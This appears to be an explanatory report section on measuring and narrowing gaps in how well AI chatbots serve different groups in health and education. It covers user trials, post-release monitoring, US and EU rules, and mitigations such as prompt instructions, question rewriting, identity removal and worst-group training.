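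Asking a model to rate answers as a particular kind of person is no safer, since the personas Bui and colleagues tested failed to reproduce real professionals' views. Human ratings may also cost less than developers assume. Samiksha paid 20 rupees per evaluation, so rating all 2,430 answers once would cost 48,600 rupees, or somewhat over $500, before recruitment, training and checking. A developer with a larger test could have people rate a sample in every language and use a model for the rest only in languages where its scores match theirs.

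## Testing with real users

A patient having a heart attack can get excellent advice from a chatbot and still stay at home. Researchers can measure how good the chatbot's answer is, how well a person does with its help, or what happens to that person afterwards. For chest pain, this means measuring whether the chatbot advises calling an ambulance, whether the user decides to call one, and whether the user recovers. Most studies measure only the answer, as the vignette test of ChatGPT Health did, because following patients takes weeks and usually requires thousands of participants.

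### Equal answers, unequal outcomes

Suppose that people in two groups need urgent care, and a chatbot correctly tells 90% of each group to go to hospital. In the first group, 80% of those who get this advice understand and accept it, and 90% of those who accept it can reach a hospital. In the second group, both figures are 60%. The share who get care is about 65% in the first group (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) and 32% in the second (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6). A paired test would find no difference between the groups, because the chatbot gave them the same advice. A developer could narrow the gap by using plainer wording or having the chatbot ask whether the person has a way to get to hospital.

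An accurate answer can do more harm to someone without a regular doctor than to someone who has one. In *Solidarity or Segregation?*, Barnhart (2026) gives the example of a patient who can't afford their medicine and asks what happens if they take a dose late. A true answer that the immediate risk is low might encourage them to skip doses, which can be fatal in diabetes. A regular doctor might notice the skipped doses. Barnhart presents this harm as plausible but has no data on how often it happens.

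### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people assess symptoms with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

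The Oxford team then recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They chose one of five actions and named the conditions they had considered. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

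The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a human user:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. Chatbot users chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

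The table shows that much of the information was lost between participants and models, in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when talking to participants than when they had the whole scenario. Participants then left out many of the conditions the models did mention. With GPT-4o, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations, so in at least 31% of all conversations the participant saw a relevant condition and didn't name it.

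Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

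In one alarming example, two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, but Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started. If some groups are less likely to know which details matter, a chatbot that doesn't ask about them will serve those groups worse, even if it gives everyone the same answer to the same message.

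The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% probably exaggerates how much the conversation lowers performance. The models working alone had the full written scenario, and they may have listed more conditions than the participants, who named 1.33 on average. The participants were also imagining the symptoms, whereas real patients know their own symptoms better but may be too frightened to describe them well. The comparison with the control group avoids the first problem, because both groups were people with the same scenarios and questions.

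The main article doesn't break down the results by education or language. Participants reported their education and English fluency beforehand, and supplementary tables contain tests of whether these factors distorted the results, as well as a breakdown by sex. Everyone had to speak English, so the trial can't show how people who don't speak it would do. The trial was also small for comparing groups, because detecting a fall in accuracy from 45% to 35% takes about 370 responses from each group, and each chatbot had 600 responses in total.

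### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict the results

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without users would have revealed the problem by giving the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. An exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a patient has to work out which facts to mention.

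The team also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, telling it to play a patient with no medical knowledge consulting one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

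Simulated patients were poor even at predicting which scenarios real users would find hard. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing an action and no higher at naming conditions. Simulating patients with little schooling to look for gaps between groups would raise a further problem, because models already do badly at imitating the views of particular professions.

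### Trials with newer models

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. Later trials have used newer models, but most compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people do better with a chatbot than without one.

A chatbot can get some of the missing information by asking for it. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described real symptoms to one of five versions of Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers compared the top five diagnoses with those that participants later reported getting from a healthcare provider. The four interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average. A set list of questions from medical training worked about as well as letting the model choose its own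 (77.5% against 72.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

This should help people who don't know which symptoms matter. But the study had no group without AI, and it scored the model's list, not what users understood or did next. In the Oxford study, many users failed to pick out the right condition even after the model had named it.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a basic Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot with versions that led patients through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the structured versions felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the basic one. Clinicians also rated the structured conversations as more complete. However, their ratings were not significantly correlated with the patients' ratings, so developers can't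 treat user satisfaction as evidence of good medical content. The participants were English-speaking US adults with Android phones. The trial excluded people who were pregnant or had known mental health disorders, two groups that may need different advice.

A Chinese trial is closer to the Oxford design. It compared laypeople using DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine, according to Syfrah, a site that reproduces trial registry entries. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* reports that the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. That many participants could allow comparisons by education or age, which the Oxford trial was too small for.

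### Clinics in Kenya

A trial in Kenya measured GPT-4o's advice, the clinicians' decisions and the patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, worked with 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most primary care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' record system with or without GPT-4o, which read their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

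A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 AI responses that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The panel thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Still, officers with AI wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times those of officers without it.

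AI didn't clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

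The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted ones favour AI. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, comparing the raw totals is misleading, so the adjusted figure is fairer. But an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and they conclude that any real benefit is probably modest.

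The effect didn't seem to vary with patients' age or sex, but only 196 patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Just 136 patients were over 55, and at the average rate about three of them would have had a treatment failure, so the trial provides almost no information about whether AI helped older patients. The clinics also had regular audits and feedback, so AI might help more in places with less support.

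### Hospitals in China

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot with 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, people in the groups that used the chatbot spent about three and a half minutes describing the problem to it, and it wrote a report for the doctor. Patients, carers, doctors and health workers helped design the chatbot, which had features for people with limited literacy.

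Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for people who used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. The chatbot users also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale). Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their ratings, and shorter consultations aren't necessarily better.

The chatbot shortened consultations significantly at every level of education and income and for both sexes. This is encouraging, since 37% of participants earned less than 2,000 yuan a month, but it doesn't show that all groups benefited equally. Only 100 chatbot users and 105 people in the control group had no more than a primary school education. If consultation times varied as much within each group as they did overall, the time saved by the least and most educated people would have to differ by about 0.8 minutes, almost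 two-thirds of the average saving, for the difference to be statistically significant.

Participants overall reported a significant improvement in how attentive the doctor was, but high-income participants did not. The high-income group was the smallest of the three income groups, so it may have had a similar improvement that the trial was too small to detect. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot helps poorer patients more. A direct test of whether the effect differs between income groups would be more informative than a separate test in each.

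### Tutoring in Nigeria, Ghana and Turkey

A tutoring system can help students finish an exercise without teaching them anything, so researchers need to test students again without the system. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, a loss that the hints largely prevented.

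In Nigeria, a World Bank trial published in 2025 gave secondary school students six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students outside the programme, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Girls gained more than boys, and students with higher starting marks gained more than those with lower ones. A programme like this could narrow the gap between the sexes while widening the gap between strong and weak students. The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra teaching time.

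A 2024 trial in Ghana tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp. About 1,000 students took part, and those with access used it for an hour a week over eight months on top of their normal lessons. Their scores improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of other students. The researchers assigned whole schools to each group, and there were only 11, so one or two unusually good schools could have strongly affected the result.

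AI can also reduce differences in students' learning caused by teaching quality. In a US trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what a human tutor might say next, students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic when their tutor had access to it. For students of low-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points.

### Usage logs and monitoring after release

Companies can also study logs of how people use a product, which avoid the problem of unnatural test prompts because they contain real questions in people's own words. In 2024, OpenAI used real requests to test whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers. Its researchers generated answers to the same requests for users with different names, and a language model compared the answers so that people didn't have to read private conversations. The overall quality was the same for names associated with different sexes and races. Fewer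 than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. Human raters agreed with the language model more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones, so the results on race are less certain. The models in that study are now out of date.

Logs rarely show what happened to the user. Someone who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or given up. Comparisons between products are also hard to interpret. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared records from a symptom questionnaire and a chatbot that used the same medical reasoning software. The study was not randomised, so a difference could come from the design of the tool or from the people who used it.

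Asking users what happened works only if they reply. Tan and colleagues' app invited people to a follow-up survey after 14 days and got responses for 95 of 866 conversations. In Kenya, research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost track of only 90 of about 9,700. If people who had a bad experience are less likely to answer a notification, a survey will make the product look better than it is and may hide a gap between groups.

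Monitoring has to continue after release because a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A hospital could keep a fixed set of paired cases and run them again after every update. It could also have clinicians score a sample of real conversations each month, with equal numbers in each language, because a random sample of 200 would include only about six in a language that 3% of patients use.

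To directly compare how well its product serves different groups, a company needs to know which users belong to each group. But a database that links ethnicity to medical questions could do serious harm if it leaked. One solution is to ask volunteers for their ethnicity and store it separately from their conversations, though volunteers may not be typical users. Language is easier to identify because it is visible in the messages.

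Guessing which group people belong to from their names requires less data collection, but wrong guesses make gaps in accuracy between groups look smaller. Suppose a chatbot is 90% accurate for group A and 80% accurate for group B. If 20% of the people labelled A are really in B, the measured accuracy for A is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88%. If 10% of those labelled B are really in A, the measured accuracy for B is 81%. The measured gap would then be 7 points instead of 10. This assumes that people with misleading names get answers as accurate as others in their real group.

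### What the law requires

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funding. The health department's rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include paper flowcharts for triage as well as software. Healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of the protected traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools.

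Providers had to comply with the rule by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that spring that the department's enforcement plans had become less clear. In June 2026, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule's provisions on gender identity, which a court had struck down. LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* reports that the rule's other bans on discrimination remain in force.

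The rule doesn't prescribe a particular test or set a maximum acceptable gap. A kidney formula that adjusts for race clearly uses a protected trait as an input, but it is less clear how a hospital should treat a language model that reads free-text notes, where a patient's race might appear anywhere. A paired test would be one way to show reasonable efforts. The rule also requires a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical text, which probably includes many discharge instructions. A company that sells a chatbot directly to the public and receives no federal health funding probably falls outside Section 1557.

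The EU's AI Act goes further, but its main duties for health and education don't apply yet. It classes some uses as high-risk, including deciding who gets into a school or university, marking students' work, detecting cheating in exams and triaging emergency patients. AI medical devices are also high-risk if they need outside certification. Developers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for bias, monitor the systems after release and, where appropriate, tell buyers how well the systems perform for particular groups. The Act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards, if other data would not be enough.

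An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as education and emergency triage, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU laws on medical devices and data protection still apply in the meantime. A school that adopts a general chatbot to mark exams could take on the developer's duties itself, including the duty to check for bias, but a student asking the chatbot for help with an essay doesn't make it high-risk.

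## Methods for reducing gaps

Developers who find a gap can try to close it by changing the prompt, the model or the product around the model. Changing the prompt takes the least work, because it needs no new training and works even on models that only their owners can modify, but its effects vary widely between models.

### Instructions to ignore irrelevant details

*Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) tests a one-sentence instruction on two invented epilepsy cases. In the first, a 32-year-old has collapsed and shaken uncontrollably three times, and the model must name the likely diagnosis. In the second, a 25-year-old with epilepsy has had a seizure despite taking medication, and the model must say whether to change the treatment. One version of each case describes a well-off man, such as a banker from Texas. The other describes a poor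 woman, such as an undocumented migrant from Mexico in dirty clothes.

Six models answered each version ten times with the instruction and ten times without it, giving 480 responses. The instruction was to imagine that any irrelevant facts were different and to answer with those facts removed, but it didn't specify which facts were irrelevant. With the instruction, the accuracy gap between the man and the woman fell on average from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 points for treatment. Each cell below gives the accuracy for the man, then the woman.

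| Model | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 70% / 0% | 80% / 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 30% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 20% | 70% / 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
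| Grok 4.1 | 60% / 0% | 10% / 20% | 10% / 30% | 30% / 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% / 0% | 80% / 30% | 0% / 10% | 20% / 0% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 account for almost all of the improvement. In the other four models, the average gap fell from 42.5 to 40 points for diagnosis and rose from 12.5 to 15 points for treatment. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the woman's diagnosis fell from 30% to zero. With only ten runs, chance could explain that fall, but not Gemini's rise from zero to 100%.

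The two versions differ in sex, nationality and wealth, so the results don't show which of these affected the models' answers. Bhansali and colleagues also didn't test adding an unrelated sentence, so some of the improvement may come from prompting the model to think again. A hospital could try the instruction at almost no cost, but it would need to test it on its own model with many more than two cases.

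An instruction about fairness can also backfire. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, adding one sentence about equity raised from 0.7% to 33.1% the share of responses that brought in a race or social background the prompt hadn't stated. The rate ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the sentence's wording. Most additions were harmless general statements, and average accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. But in one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a 40-year-old woman's thyroid disease until the researchers added the sentence. It then discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose the wrong disease.

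### Rewriting the question

Software can also rewrite a message before the model answers it, so users don't have to learn how to phrase a prompt. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, tested this in August 2026 on medical exam questions. GPT-5.5 reworded each question three ways, in the styles of someone with low literacy, a typical adult and a college-educated person, without changing the medical facts. A fourth version, the "prompt engineer", kept the original question and added instructions to reason systematically. GPT-5.4-mini then answered all the versions.

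| Style | Accuracy | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 82.6% | not tested |
| Low literacy | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Everyday user | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Educated user | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Prompt engineer | 83.4% | 83.9% |

The study summarises such results in a single number:

Prompt Equity Score = 1 − (standard deviation of the accuracies ÷ mean accuracy)

Before rewriting, the mean was 82.8% and the standard deviation was 0.34 points, so the score was 1 − 0.34 ÷ 82.8, or 0.996. The score measures only how similar the accuracies are, so a model that gets 30% right in every style scores a perfect 1. A model that gets 94% right in four styles and 74% in the fifth scores only 0.91, although it is far more accurate in every style. Anyone using the score therefore needs to report the lowest accuracy too.

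The rewriting software turned each message into a clearly organised prompt with standard guidance on reasoning. For example, it changed "3 HIV medicines" to "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". The gap between the low-literacy and prompt-engineer versions fell from 1.0 to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the gap has gone. The 95% confidence interval after rewriting runs from −0.8 to 1.8 points, which includes the original gap of 1.0. It is also wider than the interval before rewriting (0.1 to 1.9), so even an unchanged gap of 1.0 would not have been significant after rewriting. A better analysis would test how much the gap changed.

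The original gap may also have had little to do with literacy. Only one of the ten comparisons between styles was significant, and it involved the version with added reasoning instructions. The low-literacy version scored 0.2 points below the original question. Still, accuracy rose in every style, so rewriting may be worth the extra step even if it does little to narrow gaps.

The gaps are much larger when patients tell a story. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, used a model to retell 1,000 exam cases in the first person. One retelling focused on money and work, and another focused on family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. Twelve small open models got 63.5% right when the cases were written in a clinician's voice, 54.6% with the first retelling and 53.1% with the second. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia said, "I do not see phantoms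 or spirits that are not there". Most of the models then chose a different dementia that is known for causing hallucinations.

The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the model wrote them with more randomness, so the voice may not be the only cause. The team compared several remedies on the 11 models that could carry them out:

| Method | Clinical version | Patients' versions | Gap (points) |
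|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore how the patient talks | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Extract facts into a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |

Rewriting halved the gap, mostly by improving answers to the patients' versions. The form left almost the same gap but made the answers worse for everyone, partly because it lost more of the medical facts.

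A serious drawback of rewriting is that models invent details. In 34% of the rewritten patient stories, the model gave an age in years that the patient had not stated, and it was typically wrong by eight years. Between 19% and 29% of the stories, depending on the retelling, contained an invented measurement or dose. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing the software to state only values that appear in them.

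Rewriting also seems to work less well when the model has to notice prejudice in a text. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on clinical notes that cast doubt on patients or blamed them, such as a note that a man "is insisting" his pain is severe. The models recommended less intensive care than they did for neutral notes, and a single such sentence was enough to change decisions. Having the models rewrite the notes neutrally helped less than having them reason for longer, and neither method solved the problem. The researchers suggest that models struggle to identify this language even though it influences them.

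### Removing identity details

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective, three-step method that removes a user's stated identity only where it doesn't matter. Suppose someone writes, "I am a full-time worker and a senior citizen. Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

1. Software finds the identity terms, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed. Here it should drop "full-time worker" and keep "senior citizen", because the drug's risks rise with age.
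2. A model rewrites the question without the irrelevant term, and the main model answers the new version.
3. If the product adapts its style to the user, a model adjusts the wording and then checks that the meaning is the same. If it isn't, the user gets the answer from the second step.

The team tested the first two steps with 18 stated identities, covering education, religion, race, work, age and gender. They measured how far each identity's score was from the average across identities. The figures below, in percentage points, are averages for three freely downloadable models.

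| Test | No remedy | Instruction not to use identity | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| General knowledge | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Removing identity from the prompt reduced the variation by 57% to 89%, whereas the instruction increased it on harmful requests. With identity removed, Llama 3.3 scored about the same as when the prompt never mentioned one, so the rewriting did not measurably lower its performance. But most of the original differences were small, and the large one for general knowledge came almost entirely from one model, gpt-oss-20B.

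The software may remove something the answer needs. Zhang and colleagues found that people agreed with 98.8% of 500 rewrites, but the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, where identity seldom matters. If identity mattered in only one question in 50, software that always removed it would be right 98% of the time. In one error they describe, the software removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

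Such errors would be more common and more harmful in health. Even in the epilepsy experiment, the woman's country is a borderline case. It could matter because a tapeworm infection of the brain is a common cause of seizures in parts of Latin America, although her normal scan makes that infection unlikely. Her dirty clothes are irrelevant. This method depends on difference awareness, which models already have trouble with.

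A health service could reduce the risk by always keeping age, sex, pregnancy, medicines and housing. It could also generate answers with and without the other details, and have a clinician check the cases where the two answers disagree. The method does not help people whose dialect or writing style reveals their background, because it removes only the identities they state.

### Adding training examples

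Training on more text in a neglected language can improve a model's answers in it, especially if the model is small. Yang, Li and colleagues trained two models with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on medical questions in 12 languages. Average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 57.3% for MedGemma-4B and from 43.8% to 62.2% for Qwen3-4B, with particularly large gains in languages such as Wolof and Zulu. Models of this size are useful to clinics that can't run a large one, but both scored well below the best commercial model's 77%.

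The gains may be smaller outside the test. The training and test questions came from the same collections, and the same kind of software translated both, so the models could have learned the software's translation patterns as well as the languages. A test with expert-corrected translations, such as HealMed, would help to separate these two effects. Machine translation is probably an even worse source of dialect text, so developers could instead pay dialect speakers to contribute messages.

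In education, the missing examples may be very specific. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. Full-mark answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the total, so a scoring model could get nearly all of them wrong with little effect on its average error.

Researchers had GPT-4o imitate the style of real English learners while expressing the scientific content of other students' top answers. A second model discarded unconvincing results. For each of five test questions, the researchers added 20 of these answers to about 1,400 real ones and trained a small scoring model. Without the extra answers, the model widened the gap in top marks between the two groups by an average of 1.2 percentage points compared with human marking. With them, the increase was 0.7 points, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

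Copying or paraphrasing the few existing top answers gave little or no improvement. Adding twenty real answers reduced the average gap to 0.9 points, but results varied so much between training runs that the artificial answers may not be better than real ones. On one of the five questions, the artificial answers made the gap slightly worse. The method also assumes that content can be separated from language, which would be false in an English exam.

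Training on paired essays can teach a scoring model more directly that two differently written essays deserve the same mark. In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) matched essays by native and second-language writers with nearly the same human score. They trained the model to represent these essays similarly, and to represent essays with clearly different scores differently. Among the best essays, the model had underscored second-language writers by 0.103 more than native writers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new training reduced this gap to 0.062 and improved agreement with human scores. Giving second-language essays more weight had reduced the gap by only 9%.

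Pairing, like the fairness check that compares essays at equal human scores, assumes that the human scores are fair. If the markers were prejudiced against second-language writers, pairing would match a strong essay by such a writer with a weaker one by a native speaker and train the model to treat the two as equal.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what training tries to achieve. As *RobustDebias* (2026) explains, ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is. In preference training with several groups of raters, this objective is:

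minimise (share of examples from group 1 × loss for group 1) + (share from group 2 × loss for group 2) + …

The alternative is to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise the largest of (loss for group 1, loss for group 2, …)

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, and the prompt states which group the user belongs to. The loss for one example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the answer that group prefers. For simplicity, p is the same for every example from a group. Training could lead to any of three models:

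| Model | p for group A | p for group B | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Ordinary training selects model 1, which usually gets group B's preference wrong. Under worst-group training, model 2 scores better than model 1 because the highest group loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51. Model 3 scores better still, although group A does much worse and group B gains only one percentage point. A developer can avoid this trade-off by minimising a mixture of the two objectives.

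*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a common form of preference training. The method gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training. In a simplified version, the two groups start with weights of 0.5, and each step multiplies a group's weight by e to the power of its loss. For model 1, this multiplies A's weight by 1.11 and B's by 3.33. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.25 and 0.75, so group B's examples have three times as much influence as group A's. The method improved results for the worst-served groups on surveys of opinion in different countries, a very different task from giving medical advice.

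Later, *TPO* (2026) extended the idea to allow for groups whose questions and preferences may differ from those in the training data. In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to medical images, such as chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They trained models by rewarding correct diagnoses, and gave more weight to groups that were small or that the model often misdiagnosed. If one group is 100 times as large as another, the smaller group's share of the influence rises from about 1% to 9%.

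They measured accuracy by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With their method, the largest gap between age and sex groups was 0.053 for one model, compared with 0.092 after ordinary training. For a second model, MedGemma-4B, the improvement was much smaller (0.072 against 0.080). Overall F1 rose slightly in both, but only to about 0.3. An established method that targets the worst-served group left slightly larger gaps than ordinary training did (0.096 and 0.087), so targeting a group doesn't guarantee that it will benefit.

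These methods usually require a group label for each training example. Dai and colleagues also tried a version without group labels, which instead grouped cases by how often the model got them right. It narrowed the gap for the first model but widened it to 0.107 for MedGemma. Group labels can also be too broad, since a group called "Asian" or "over 75" can contain a badly served minority.

### Changing the product

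Some gaps arise because the model lacks information, and a company can fix these without changing the model. A chatbot can ask clarifying questions, as the interviewing versions in the SymptomAI study did. Besides symptoms, it can ask about circumstances, such as whether someone has a fridge for their antibiotic. But if 5% of users give up at each question, 23% will have given up after five. A chatbot should therefore start with questions that could reveal an emergency, and skip those whose answers wouldn't change its advice.

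A retriever can supply current local guidelines, such as the screening ages for the user's country. The company has to keep the collection up to date, and the chatbot has to find out where the user lives. Retrieval can also create a gap, because retrievers find relevant medical answers less reliably for questions in African American English.

One method is to translate the question into English, have the model answer it in English and translate the answer back. In HealMed's multiple-choice tests, MedGemma-27B got 80% right in English and 33% in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 got 86.7% and 81.3%. Suppose translation preserves everything needed in 85% of Zulu questions, and the model guesses among five options in the rest. MedGemma's accuracy would rise to 71% (0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 20), but GPT-5.4's would fall to 77%. Translation therefore suits models that are weak in the user's language, not those that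 already handle it well. Translating the answer back can add further errors, such as a wrong dose.

A chatbot can refer difficult cases to a person. This protects patients only if the chatbot detects difficult cases equally well in every group, and small models are often worse at signalling uncertainty in lower-resource languages. A safer rule would base referrals on test results, for example by sending a nurse every question about medicine doses that is asked in a language where the model has tested poorly.

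Referring conversations to staff can replace a gap in accuracy with a gap in waiting time if too few staff speak the patients' languages. If a service refers 5% of 9,000 conversations in English and 30% of 1,000 in Zulu, 300 of its 750 referrals will be in Zulu. If only one nurse in ten speaks Zulu, those patients will wait much longer.

### Equality by making one group worse off

Any of these methods can narrow a gap by lowering the better-served group's results. In the epilepsy experiment, Grok's gap in diagnosis went from 60 points in the man's favour to 10 points in the woman's, mainly because its accuracy for the man fell from 60% to 10%. The levelling-down objection to equality, as philosophers call it, is that a change can make a group more equal while harming some people and helping nobody. The objection is strong for medical advice, because one patient gains nothing when another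 gets a worse answer.

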